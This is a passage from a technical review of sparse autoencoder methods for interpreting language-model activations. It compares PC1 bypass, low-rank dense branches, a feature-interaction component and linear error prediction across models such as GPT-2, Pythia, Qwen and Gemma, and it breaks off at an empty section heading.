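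The rule follows almost directly from the definitions, so we learn little about language models from its accuracy. The rule is useful in practice because anyone who knows PC1's share can convert a published FVU into a content error.

Public dictionaries differ widely in how much error PC1 hides. The median ratio of content error to total FVU is 98.8 for Qwen Scope, a collection of SAEs for Qwen3 models, and 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2. For Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, it is at most 1.05. Lieberum and colleagues excluded the special tokens at the start and end of texts from Gemma Scope's training data, and Delisle and Tan also excluded them from the evaluation. These tokens account for most of PC1's dominance in Gemma 2 2B. Even without them, the ratio reaches 1.25 at that model's middle layer and 1.56 at Gemma 2 9B's.

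Qwen Scope excluded extremely long activations from training. One of its SAEs for layer 7 has a total FVU of 1.02 on all tokens, slightly worse than predicting the mean. Without the longest 0.8% of activations, total FVU falls to 0.24 and the ratio to 1.03, so the dictionary is reasonable for ordinary tokens but useless for the extreme ones.

### The bypass procedure

PC1 bypass has four steps:

1. Compute the mean $\mu$ of the training activations.
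2. Find PC1, a vector $v_1$ of length one, from a sample of centred activations. Delisle and Tan use the first 50,000.
3. For each activation $x$, compute the coefficient $c = v_1^T(x-\mu)$ and train the SAE on $x - \mu - c\,v_1$.
4. When using the SAE, add the mean and the PC1 part back to its output.

The complete reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \mu + b_{dec} + Dz + c\,v_1$$

For example, suppose a centred activation is (50, 3, 4) and PC1 is the first axis. Then $c = 50$, and the SAE receives (0, 3, 4). If it returns (0, 2.8, 4.1), the final reconstruction is (50, 2.8, 4.1) plus the mean. Delisle and Tan don't force the SAE's output to be perpendicular to PC1, so its latents can still add a little along that direction.

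The coefficient $c$ is taken directly from the original activation, so the SAE no longer has to learn PC1. For the same reason, a near-perfect reconstruction of PC1 is not evidence that anyone understands it.

Adding the first principal component (PC1) back is essential. When Delisle and Tan fixed the PC1 coefficient at its average for all tokens, loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 3.93 to 4.73 in GPT-2.

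### Effects on sharing and reconstruction

The table lists the results for ordinary SAEs first, then for SAEs with bypass. Top-50 sharing is the percentage of the 50 most important latents that recur in another run.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Top-50 sharing | Content error | Splice cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 5.5 → 73.0 | 0.141 → 0.137 | 0.081 → 0.074 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 47.5 → 81.0 | 0.113 → 0.112 | 0.176 → 0.175 |
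| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 13.0 → 83.0 | 0.149 → 0.147 | 0.159 → 0.147 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 6.0 → 92.0 | 0.227 → 0.223 | 0.108 → 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 4.0 → 95.5 | 0.284 → 0.278 | 0.238 → 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 39.5 → 94.5 | 0.255 → 0.243 | 0.089 → 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6.0 → 99.5 | 0.330 → 0.218 | 0.115 → 0.065 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 87.0 → 93.5 | 0.208 → 0.206 | 0.089 → 0.084 |
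| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 92.0 → 94.5 | 0.217 → 0.215 | 0.080 → 0.078 |

Top-50 sharing improves greatly wherever it was low, but the tiles are no longer in the top 50, and less influential latents have replaced them. In GPT-2, ablating one of the original top 50 raised the loss by 0.097 on average, compared with 0.014 for one of the top 50 under bypass.

The bypass does not consistently make the dictionary as a whole more reproducible. Dictionary-wide sharing was between 44% and 68% with or without it. With the bypass, sharing rose from 48% to 61% in Qwen-2.5-7B but fell slightly in GPT-2 and all four Pythia models.

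The low sharing rates also depend partly on how one measures importance. Delisle and Tan replaced each active latent's value with another of its positive values instead of setting it to zero. On GPT-2, top-50 sharing was then 83% without bypass and 85% with it. On Pythia-1.4B, bypass still raised sharing from 27.5% to 95.5%, so zeroing doesn't explain the whole effect.

The reconstruction gains are small in every model except Qwen-2.5-7B. Bypass reduced content error by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the others. It reduced splice cost by 43.8% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.6% to 10.6% in the others.

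The number of latents that bypass frees helps explain why Qwen-2.5-7B benefits so much. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents in an ordinary SAE have an alignment with PC1 of at least 0.01 on tokens with massive activations. On ordinary tokens, 27 active latents are aligned with PC1 in Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with only about three in GPT-2.

Bypass uses one more coefficient than an ordinary SAE with the same $k$, so Delisle and Tan also trained bypass SAEs with $k = 63$. These kept 99% of the reduction in content error on Qwen-2.5-7B, 80% on Pythia-1.4B, 75% on GPT-2 and 68% on Gemma 2 2B. Most of the gain therefore doesn't come from the extra coefficient.

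The equal-budget comparison is less favourable to bypass when measured by the model's prediction loss. With the SAE spliced into GPT-2, the loss was 4.116 for bypass with $k = 63$ and 4.114 for the ordinary SAE. Even with $k = 64$, bypass only matched the ordinary SAE. The 8.3% reduction in the loss added by splicing into GPT-2 comes from a different set of texts and a single seed, so it may not be robust. On Qwen-2.5-7B, bypass with $k = 63$ lowered the loss from 2.505 to 2.465.

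Bypass has little to correct where PC1 isn't dominant. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 holds 11% of the variance, bypass changed top-50 sharing from 96% to 92%. Even in DINOv2, an image model whose PC1 holds 96% of the variance, bypass reduced content error only from 0.343 to 0.333. Sharing across the whole dictionary dropped from 29% to 17%, so bypass can make a dictionary less reproducible overall.

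Crosscoders, which use one dictionary to reconstruct two sets of activations, improved more. Delisle and Tan trained them on four pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, such as those from two layers. Removing PC1 from both sets raised top-50 sharing from 3–4% to 83–93% and reduced content error by 21–31%. Removing a random direction from each set instead left sharing below 4%, so the improvement in sharing is specific to PC1.

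### Interpretability, probing and steering

Delisle and Tan tested whether the important latents also became easier to explain. One language model wrote the explanations, and another used them to predict activations. The score is the chance that the predictions rank an active passage above an inactive one, so random guessing would score about 0.5. They scored the top 100 latents twice, swapping the two models' roles the second time.

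Scores for the top latents rose in GPT-2, three Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B. In Pythia-1.4B, they rose from 0.55 to 0.73 when one model wrote the explanations and from 0.67 to 0.74 when the other did. But scores fell from about 0.83 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B with either model explaining, and by about 0.04 in Gemma 2 2B.

The drop in Llama-3.1-8B may not be a real loss. The model's tiles are active almost only on the marker that opens a text, so a description such as "active at the start" would predict their activity very well. Bypass removes these easy cases from the ranking.

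For 100 latents chosen at random, bypass changed the scores by at most about 0.03 in either direction. The improvement therefore comes mainly from which latents reach the top of the ranking. It also shrinks in a harder test, where the passages that don't activate the tested latent do activate another with a similar direction. In GPT-2, top scores in that test rose from 0.41 to 0.63 with one explaining model but fell from 0.63 to 0.62 with the other.

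Bypass had almost no effect on sparse probing. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 latents for two sentiment tasks, a news topic task and an emotion task. Bypass changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. With a single latent, it lowered average accuracy from 59.1% to 56.6% in GPT-2 and raised it from 58.2% to 60.0% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

They also used the latents to change the model's grammar. They wrote prompts in which the subject and another noun could each be singular or plural. For each prompt, they replaced the values of five important latents with those from a matching prompt whose subject was plural instead of singular, or the reverse. The edit succeeded if it made the model switch between "is" and "are", but the model did not switch when the values came from a prompt where only the other noun had changed in number.

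| Model | Ordinary top 50 | Ordinary top 50 without PC1-aligned latents | Bypass top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

Leaving PC1-aligned latents out of the ranking did better than bypass on GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, although it uses the ordinary dictionary. The ordinary SAEs already contained latents that could change the verb, but they ranked below the top 50 because tiles ranked higher. A second version of the experiment, which edited the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, gave higher success rates, but filtering the ranking again beat bypass on those two models.

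Delisle and Tan also tried to change which person a sentence names as the recipient of something. On GPT-2, the best method used a filtered ranking and succeeded 12% of the time. No method exceeded 4% on the other models.

### Alternatives to bypass

For an existing SAE, Delisle and Tan recommend excluding latents with an alignment of at least 0.01 from importance rankings. This removes 0.7% to 3.9% of the latents in use and gives top-50 sharing of 77.5% to 96%, about the same as bypass. It needs no retraining, but it doesn't change the reconstruction. On GPT-2, just ignoring the first position when measuring importance raised sharing from 5.5% to 70%.

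**Penalising large latent values.** An L1 penalty discourages indirect codes for PC1 because their latent values have a larger sum. In the 60-degree example, the two latent values add up to 20, while a single latent along PC1 would have a value of 10. Adding this penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 raised top-50 sharing from 6.4% to 94.9%. Content error stayed at 0.139, and the average number of active latents fell only from 64.0 to 63.5. In the same experiment, bypass gave 65.8% sharing and a slightly lower content error of 0.137. Using both gave 94.8% sharing and a content error of 0.137.

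With the penalty, PC1 was still spread across many latents, not gathered into one as the 60-degree example might suggest. The number of latents with intermediate alignment rose from 65 to 1,307, and these still made up 73% of the top 50. Most of them now recurred across runs, so the penalty mainly made different runs learn similar codes. The right penalty strength also depends on the training setup. In another GPT-2 experiment, where Delisle and Tan limited the size of each training update, the same penalty left almost no latents active, and the content error was 1.0.

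SAEs that use ReLU and an L1 penalty instead of TopK had top-50 sharing of at least 95% in all eight models tested. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs had the same problem as TopK. Gerasimov and colleagues likewise found that 81% of latents in a ReLU SAE for GPT-2 recurred in nearly every run, compared with 52% for TopK. But the more stable ReLU SAE explained less of the variance, 83% compared with 89% for the TopK SAE.

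On GPT-2, Delisle and Tan initialised one latent along PC1 and then trained normally. The median number of tiles fell from 65 to one, and top-50 sharing rose from 5.5% to 68%. But content error rose from 0.149 to 0.165, while bypass lowered it to 0.144 in the same experiment.

Whitening or filtering the training data also reduces PC1's influence on training. The table compares both approaches with bypass at the same total number of coefficients. "Loss" is the model's loss with the SAE spliced in.

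| Method | GPT-2 content error | GPT-2 loss | Qwen-2.5-7B content error | Qwen-2.5-7B loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.137 | 4.114 | 0.323 | 2.505 |
| PC1 bypass, $k = 63$ | 0.134 | 4.116 | 0.202 | 2.465 |
| Whitening | 0.134 | 4.136 | 0.196 | 2.465 |
| Training without extreme activations | 76.9 | 5.320 | 253 | 2.866 |

On Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening matches bypass on content error and loss, but only bypass also lowers total error. On GPT-2, whitening matches bypass on content error but gives a worse loss. Training without extreme activations fails on both models and doesn't reliably help on the remaining tokens. On those tokens in Qwen-2.5-7B, content error was 0.343 with this filter, 0.278 for the standard SAE and 0.236 with bypass.

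**Removing more components.** Nearly all the improvement in sharing comes from the first component. Delisle and Tan removed up to 50 leading components from Pythia-160M activations before training:

| Components removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-50 sharing | 4% | 86% | 90% | 84% | 80% | 74% | 84% |

This experiment used only two seeds and one million training tokens, so the differences after the first removal may be noise. The results show no sign that the later components cause the same instability as PC1.

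### The remaining error

Even with bypass, the SAEs leave 11% to 28% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, but they do much better than PCA with the same number of coefficients. In GPT-2, the bypass SAE leaves 14% unexplained, compared with 54% for the next 64 principal components and 36% for the best 64 components chosen separately for each token.

Some of the remaining error comes from the SAE's limited size. In one GPT-2 experiment, doubling the dictionary reduced content error from 0.149 to 0.131, about four times the improvement from bypass. Allowing 128 active latents instead of 64 reduced it to 0.113. But the larger dictionary still had 64 tiles, so extra latents alone do not make an SAE represent PC1 consistently.

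### What PC1 does in the model

PC1 seems to carry little of the content people usually want to explain. In Pythia-1.4B, its coefficient has a correlation above 0.999 with the length of the activation. Classifiers that use only PC1 reach 38% to 40% average accuracy on Delisle and Tan's four probing tasks, compared with 79% to 86% for the full activation. Removing PC1 from the activation changes accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

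The model also depends on PC1, because massive activations help create attention sinks, tokens that get most of the attention from many attention heads regardless of their meaning. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, normalisation turns massive activations into nearly constant vectors, which the model can use like fixed parameters.

Delisle and Tan's interventions support this account for some models. When they replaced each token's PC1 coefficient with the average for its position in the text, the loss stayed at 2.60 in Llama-3.1-8B and rose only from 3.929 to 3.933 in GPT-2. For these models, PC1 bypass could almost use a fixed coefficient for each position, and its dense component has a fairly clear explanation.

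In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same replacement raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44. The PC1 coefficient therefore differs between tokens at the same position in ways that affect the model's predictions. Delisle and Tan tried to predict several quantities from this coefficient, including token frequency, the model's uncertainty and attention to the first token. Position was the most predictable, but the coefficient accounted for only 19% of its variance. Bypass works best on Qwen-2.5-7B, but what PC1 represents in that model is still largely unexplained.

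## Training a low-rank branch beside the dictionary

PC1 bypass computes one dense direction before SAE training and keeps it fixed. Deng and colleagues instead train a low-rank branch of several dense directions together with the dictionary, using 24 directions in their experiment on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They suspect that activations contain a low-rank, dense component that the model needs but sparse latents represent badly, and that this component, which they call a "computational scaffold", causes many of the dense latents in ordinary SAEs. Adding the branch removed most of the dense latents, and deleting what the branch had learned made the model's predictions much worse.

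### The branch and its training

The branch is a linear bottleneck. It compresses the activation to $r$ numbers and expands them again, with no nonlinear step in between. Beside an SAE, this gives

$$c = V^{T}x, \qquad z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{dec} + Uc + Dz$$

$U$ and $V$ each have one column per dense direction. With 24 directions and 2,304 dimensions, they have 110,592 entries in total, compared with about 75 million in the encoder and decoder of an SAE with 16,384 latents.

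Deng and colleagues added the branch to BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE divides its latents into nested groups and trains the smaller groups to reconstruct the activation without the rest. This encourages the first latents to represent broad concepts, which narrower latents might otherwise absorb.

The branch and the dictionary are trained to reduce the same squared error, so what each learns depends on the other. If we hold the dictionary fixed, the best branch is the rank-$r$ linear map that most accurately predicts $x - b_{dec} - Dz$ from $x$. If the dictionary were empty and $b_{dec}$ were the mean, that map would use the top $r$ principal components. A trained dictionary already explains some of the variance, so the branch shifts towards what the sparse latents reconstruct poorly. Deng and colleagues found that the branch mostly captured the top principal components and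 a few outlier dimensions, which the loss would favour whether or not they had any special role in the model.

A developer could also subtract the branch's output from the activation before encoding. This wouldn't change what the SAE can represent, because $W_{enc}(I - UV^{T})$ is just another encoder matrix. Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) similarly point out in *Shaped SAEs* that a TopK SAE's own weights can absorb linear maps placed before and after it.

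The sparsity rule doesn't apply to the branch's coefficients, so the branch can use all of them on every token. Only its rank limits how much of the activation it can reconstruct. A branch with 2,304 directions could reproduce the whole activation and leave nothing for the dictionary to reconstruct, but one with 24 has to leave out much of it.

We can't choose $r$ by minimizing the loss, since a larger branch never makes the best achievable error worse. Dense latents remain in the dictionary if $r$ is too small, but if it is too large, the branch absorbs features that the dictionary could have represented sparsely. A sensible approach could be to try several ranks while keeping $r$ plus L0 constant, and to stop when probing results no longer improve.

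### Fewer dense latents and better probes

The rank-24 branch reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. It also improved sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation for both kinds of SAE at matched sparsity.

The first result is almost automatic. Sun and colleagues found antipodal pairs of dense latents, and one signed coefficient could replace both latents in a pair, so 24 coefficients could replace up to 48 dense latents. *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* describes trade-offs between dense latents, dead latents, feature absorption and feature splitting (where several narrow latents replace one broad one), so an SAE with fewer dense latents could have more of the other problems.

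The probing results are better evidence because sparse probes normally use only the dictionary's latents. The branch can't raise the probes' accuracy by supplying its own coefficients, so the latents themselves must have become more closely tied to the tested concepts.

Removing PC1 alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce the branch's gains. Bypass barely changed the accuracy of 20-latent probes in any model that Delisle and Tan tested. They also tested it with BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, one layer after the one Deng and colleagues used. There, it raised the share of the 50 most important latents that recurred across seeds from 72.5% to 87%, but the share for the whole dictionary rose only from 60.3% to 62%. The branch's gains therefore probably come from its other directions or from training it jointly with the dictionary, though the two teams' probing tasks may also differ.

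High-variance directions may simply take up too much of an ordinary SAE's capacity, which would explain why both the low-rank branch and whitening improved probing. Whitening keeps every direction in the dictionary's input, so better probes don't show that these directions need a separate component.

"Matched sparsity" usually means equal L0, which leaves out the branch's 24 coefficients. Including them would raise the number of active coefficients by 60% at an L0 of 40, but by only 7.5% at an L0 of 320. An ordinary SAE could reproduce the branch exactly with 24 antipodal pairs of latents, using one latent from each pair on every token, so a fair baseline would have 24 more active latents. Bypass kept most of its improvement in content error after giving up one latent for this reason, but giving up 24 could reduce that improvement much more, particularly at low L0.

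### Damage from removing the component

Deng and colleagues' main evidence for the scaffold comes from removing it and measuring next-token cross-entropy. The last column of the table converts their ratios into losses, assuming a normal loss of 2.6. Delisle and Tan measured about that loss for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

| What they removed | Cross-entropy, relative to normal | Loss if normal is 2.6 |
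|---|---|---|
| The branch's 24-dimensional component | 7.5 times | 19.5 |
| The top 24 principal components | 2.8 times | 7.3 |
| The 787 sparse latents most aligned with the component | 2.9 times | 7.5 |

A loss of 19.5 is worse than the loss from giving every token equal probability, which is $\ln 256{,}000 \approx 12.5$ for Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. A 7.5-fold increase would exceed 12.5 unless the normal loss were under 1.7, which is implausibly low for a model of this size on ordinary text. Without the component, Gemma probably assigns high probability to wrong tokens rather than just being uncertain about the next one.

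Deleting information should at worst leave the model guessing. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), whose experiments include the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, uses the loss when a zero vector replaces the entire activation as a reference level. If removing 24 directions gives a higher loss than removing all 2,304, the extra loss must come from the distorted activation that remains, which is unlike any input the later layers received in training.

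Zeroing a dense component is especially likely to push activations outside their usual range. Suppose a coefficient stays near 100, with a standard deviation of about 5 across tokens. Setting it to zero moves it about 20 standard deviations from its usual value, while setting it to 100 removes the information in its variation and keeps the activation in its usual range. Massive activations make the problem worse because attention sinks depend on them. In Llama-3.1-8B, fixing the PC1 coefficient at its overall average badly damaged predictions, but using the average for each position did not.

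Replacing the branch's component with its average at each position would show how much of the 7.5-fold increase reflects information that varies between texts. Another simple check would be to remove the component everywhere except on special tokens, such as the marker that opens a text. These tokens account for most of PC1's dominance in Gemma 2 2B, so if most of the increase disappeared, much of the "scaffold" would be the mechanism behind attention sinks.

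### Two nearly identical subspaces

Deng and colleagues describe the branch's directions and the top 24 principal components as geometrically near-identical, yet removing the branch's directions raises cross-entropy far more than removing the components. They treat this as evidence that the branch found something PCA misses. They may be right, but a small geometric difference can also have a large effect for less interesting reasons.

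When an activation is very long, a small error in the removed direction leaves a large remainder. If an activation of length 3,000 lies along PC1, removing PC1 exactly leaves nothing, but removing a direction two degrees away from PC1 leaves a vector of length $3000 \times \sin 2° \approx 105$. That could be twice as long as an ordinary token's whole activation. The model would then receive a large vector in an unusual direction instead of no vector.

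A high similarity score can also hide a direction that two subspaces don't share, and that direction might be the one that matters. If two 24-dimensional subspaces share 23 directions and their remaining directions are perpendicular, their average squared cosine is still 23/24, or about 96%.

Subtracting the branch's output $UV^{T}x$ can give a different result from projecting out the subspace that $U$ spans, because the branch's coefficients can depend on directions outside that subspace. Suppose the branch has a single dense direction, (1, 0, 0), with the coefficient $x_1 - 0.75\,x_2$. For the activation (26, 8, 0), the branch's output is (20, 0, 0), so subtracting it leaves (6, 8, 0), while projection leaves (0, 8, 0). Even if the branch has exactly the same span as the principal components, subtracting its output could therefore do different damage from projecting those components out.

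The explanation most favourable to Deng and colleagues is that the directions differ in how strongly later layers use them. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues measured this at the same layer of the same model. They averaged the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the layer 12 activation changes the final layer's activation, over 1,000 prompts:

$$J = E\left[\frac{\partial h_{final}}{\partial h_{12}}\right]$$

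The singular values of $J$ measure how strongly a small change along each singular direction affects the output. They fall off quickly, so relatively few directions account for most of the effect. These need not be the directions with the most variance. If one direction has a singular value of 10 and another has 0.1, a small change of the same size has 100 times as much effect along the first, a difference that PCA does not account for.

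Squared-error training doesn't account for the model's predictions either, so the branch would find directions that strongly affect them only if those directions happened to be hard for the dictionary to reconstruct. Researchers could test this by comparing how strongly $J$ transmits the two subspaces, although $J$ only describes small changes and removing a massive activation is a large one. A more direct test would remove only the directions the subspaces don't share. If those directions carry information the predictions depend on, replacing their coefficients with values from other texts should also make the predictions much worse.

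### Sparse latents aligned with the component

Deng and colleagues compare the 7.5-fold increase with the 2.9-fold increase from ablating 787 sparse latents, and conclude that ordinary dictionaries encode the component redundantly. If many latents overlap with the component, removing even hundreds of them may leave enough of it for the model to use.

Ablating a latent removes its whole contribution, including any part outside the component, which makes the comparison less direct. Delisle and Tan measured the two parts separately for PC1 on Gemma 2 2B. Ablating 585 latents whose alignment with PC1 was more than five times the median raised the loss by 0.98. Removing only these latents' contributions along PC1 raised it by 0.19, and removing only the rest of their contributions raised it by 0.78. Most of the increase from ablating these latents therefore came from removing their contributions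 outside PC1.

The 787 latents could behave the same way. Ablating them might remove much unrelated content while leaving part of the 24-dimensional component. One could test for redundancy by removing only each latent's contribution inside the component and measuring how much of the component remains. This would also show whether the component's information is spread over many latents or whether the dictionary never captured it well.

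### Topic classification

Deng and colleagues also tested whether the component carries meaning. They classified questions by topic, using MMLU, an exam benchmark covering subjects such as law and mathematics. Accuracy was 98.7% with intact activations and fell to chance without the component. Ablating 2,048 topic-aligned sparse latents made almost no difference.

The dense component could plausibly contain a topic signal. The context-binding latents in the model's middle layers may carry one, and 24 numbers are enough to distinguish many subjects. Such a signal would also be dense, because most questions would have a topic.

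The fall to chance is weaker evidence that the dense component contains the information the classifier needs if the classifier was trained on intact activations. Suppose the classifier has to distinguish two topics. The dense component adds 50 to its score on every question, the classifier's offset subtracts 50, and a topic feature adds 1 or −1. The sign of the score then gives the right answer every time. Without the dense component, the scores are −49 and −51, so the classifier gives the same answer to every question and its accuracy falls to chance, even though the dense component contained no information about the topic.

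If a new classifier trained on the remaining 2,280 dimensions also failed, the topic information that a linear classifier can use must have been in the component. PC1 doesn't seem to be needed for such tasks, since removing it barely affected Delisle and Tan's classifiers. Training a classifier on the 24 branch coefficients alone would test whether the component is informative by itself.

The 2,048 latents don't rule out a sparse account of topic either. A question's topic affects its vocabulary, style and grammar, so many other latents could still reveal the topic.

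### One layer of one model

The evidence for the scaffold comes from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. The findings might also hold in the other middle layers, which share much of their dense subspace, but they are less likely to hold in the last few layers, where that subspace changes.

Other models could give very different results. PC1 is far more dominant in Qwen-2.5-7B than in Gemma 2 2B, so a rank-24 branch on Qwen might get most of its benefit from using its first direction to capture PC1. On Gemma, bypassing PC1 achieved little, so the other 23 directions must provide more of the benefit. The best rank and the damage from removal may depend heavily on how each model uses massive activations.

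### Claflin's component for feature interactions

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) also trains a second component together with an SAE, but for a different purpose. Claflin's dual encoding hypothesis is that activations encode both the identity of concepts and how they combine. For example, "surprise" and "birthday" together suggest joy, while "surprise" and "diagnosis" suggest anxiety. An SAE adds up the contributions of its latents, so it can represent such a combination only by giving it its own latent.

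Deng and colleagues' branch reads the activation directly. Claflin's component reads the SAE's latents and has a linear and a nonlinear part:

$$\hat{x} = b + Dz + Wz + N(p)$$

The vector $p$ contains pairwise products of latents. Each latent $i$ has a learned vector $v_i$ with 300 entries, and

$$p = \frac{1}{2}\left[\Big(\sum_i v_i z_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i (v_i z_i)^2\right]$$

where the squares apply entry by entry. If two latents contribute 2 and 3 to an entry, the result is $(25 - 13)/2 = 6$, their product. With more active latents, the formula adds up the products of all pairs without computing each one separately. A small network $N$ then converts $p$ into a correction to the activation.

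Claflin used SAEs with 50,000 latents on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B and trained the joint version on five million tokens of Wikipedia text. An earlier version trained the SAE first and then fitted the second component to the SAE's error.

| Experiment | Error of the SAE alone | Error with the second component |
|---|---|---|
| First SAE | 0.136 | not applicable |
| Sequential training, keeping the 250 strongest latents | 0.367 | 0.281 |
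| Joint training, 1,024 active latents | 0.275 | 0.162 |

Joint training reduced reconstruction error by 41.3% relative to its baseline. The reconstruction also changed the model's predictions, and joint training reduced the excess change by about 52%, compared with 30% for sequential training. But if all these errors are on the same scale, Claflin's first SAE, which had no second component, reconstructed activations better than the joint model did, so the large improvement depends on a weak baseline.

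The linear part is hard to interpret as a separate kind of encoding, because $Dz + Wz = (D + W)z$. It is a second decoder for the same latents, and an ordinary SAE could represent the sum with a single decoder. OpenLLaMA-3B activations have 3,200 dimensions, so a second decoder for 50,000 latents has 160 million entries, or 32.3% of the architecture's 496 million parameters. Claflin gives the same share for the integration components, which fits this reading.

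The linear part accounts for nearly all the improvement. It reduced the excess change in predictions by 50.9% on its own, compared with 8.6% for the nonlinear part alone and 51.9% for both together. Adding the nonlinear part to the linear part gained only one percentage point. Claflin emphasises that the nonlinear part alone achieves 16.5% of the total improvement with 3% of the parameters, but most of that overlaps with the linear part's improvement.

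Since a second decoder adds no expressive power, its benefit probably comes from training. In the sequential experiment, the original decoder may have been better suited to having more than 250 latents active, the number Claflin kept, so fitting a linear correction amounted to retraining it. In the joint experiment, the optimiser updates two decoders at once, so their sum can change faster than a single decoder. This could help considerably in a run of only five million tokens. A baseline with two decoders and no nonlinear part would separate these effects from any gain from feature interactions.

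Claflin also reports that the jointly trained latents split into two groups by the squared length of their weights, averaging about 0.05 and 0.37. The shorter ones contribute relatively more to the second component, which Claflin takes as evidence that the model separates identity from integration. However, for any matrix $A$,

$$Dz + Wz = (D + A)z + (W - A)z$$

so the division between the two decoders is arbitrary. Initialisation and the optimiser could produce the two groups without any corresponding division in OpenLLaMA. A latent with small direct weights will also tend to have a large share of its weight in the second component, simply because the shares add up to 100%.

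The joint SAE isn't very sparse either. It has 1,024 active latents, which is about a third of the number of dimensions in the activation. Gao and colleagues began to see dense solutions in GPT-2 small at the same proportion.

Claflin's hypothesis goes beyond an ordinary SAE by including a nonlinear part. To examine this part, Claflin trained a second SAE, with 7,500 latents, on the 300-dimensional interaction vectors from the sequential version. One latent responded differently to combinations of formal or informal and emotional or neutral text. Changing its value affected the scores of words from the four categories in a way that the separate effects of formality and emotion didn't explain ($p = 0.027$). The linear part showed no such interaction.

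This is modest evidence that the component captures some real interactions, because it rests mainly on one latent that Claflin selected for its sensitivity to these categories. The latents were also hard to explain by the usual method of looking at the passages that activate them most strongly. Those passages tended to centre on words such as "that" or on closing brackets, which had no clear connection to the effects Claflin had measured.

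## Adding a full linear map beside the dictionary

A linear map with no rank limit could capture far more of what the dictionary misses than a 24-direction branch can, but it could also copy the whole activation.

### The copying problem

Suppose a developer trains an SAE jointly with an unrestricted matrix $W$:

$$\hat{x} = b + Wx + Dz$$

If $W$ is the identity matrix and $b$ and $D$ are zero, then $\hat{x} = x$ for every activation. The squared error is zero, and an L0 or L1 penalty is lowest when no latent is active, so the best solution doesn't use the dictionary. With TopK, $k$ latents would still be active on every token, but the linear map would leave no error for them to reduce.

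Other kinds of autoencoder have the same problem. *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes one that compresses its input 64-fold and rebuilds it using skip connections, which carry data around the compressed stage. A connection from the raw input would bypass the compression entirely, so the autoencoder uses only two, from stages where the data is already compressed 4-fold and 16-fold. Limiting the rank of a branch beside an SAE is a similar compromise.

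Researchers can keep a full-rank map from copying its input by freezing the dictionary before fitting the map, or by using the map where the target differs from the input.

### Predicting the error of a finished SAE

Engels and colleagues took the first route in October 2024. They froze each SAE, computed its error $e(x) = x - \mathrm{Sae}(x)$, and found the matrix $B$ that best predicts this error from the activation:

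$$B = \arg\min_{B'}\ E\,\|B'x - e(x)\|^2$$

The regression also has a constant term, omitted here. They call $Bx$ the linear error and the rest, $e(x) - Bx$, the nonlinear error. The nonlinear FVU is the share of the activation's variance still unexplained after adding $Bx$ to the SAE's reconstruction.

They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They fit the regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000.

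The linear map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. The share was lower for SAEs with wider dictionaries or higher L0. A separate regression predicted only the squared length of the error. It explained 70% to 95% of the variance in squared length for most SAEs, but less in the first and last few layers.

Missing sparse features could explain why the length of the SAE's error is so predictable. Suppose an SAE lacks two features with perpendicular directions, and whenever they are present, the first has strength 3 and the second has strength 4. A linear probe with weights (3, 4) along those directions gives $9 + 16 = 25$ when both are present and 9 when only the first is, and both values equal the squared length of the error. Real features vary in strength and overlap, so the prediction is less exact.

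At a fixed L0, the nonlinear FVU barely changed with dictionary size at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. It did fall somewhat with size at the four other layers they examined, although fewer SAEs were available there. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives their fit for the total FVU at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where $M$ is the number of latents:

$$FVU \approx 0.186 + 2.708\,M^{-0.317}$$

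This gives a total error of about 0.31 for 16,384 latents and 0.22 for a million. In the smaller SAE, the linear and nonlinear errors are about equal, at roughly 0.155 each. If the nonlinear error stays at that level, the linear error shrinks to about 0.06 at a million latents. The fitted limit of 0.186 for the total error is higher than 0.155, so some linear error would remain however large the dictionary became. According to the survey, this limit is an extrapolation and not a proven minimum.

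A diffuse dense signal, the $\mathrm{Dense}(x)$ of their model, could produce such a floor. According to the survey, Gao and colleagues found that error scales as dictionary width to the power −0.26 on GPT-2 small, but only to the power −0.04 on unstructured Gaussian data of the same dimension. Doubling the width would then reduce the part of the error that shrinks by about 16% on GPT-2 small, but by only 3% on the Gaussian data.

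### How the two parts differ

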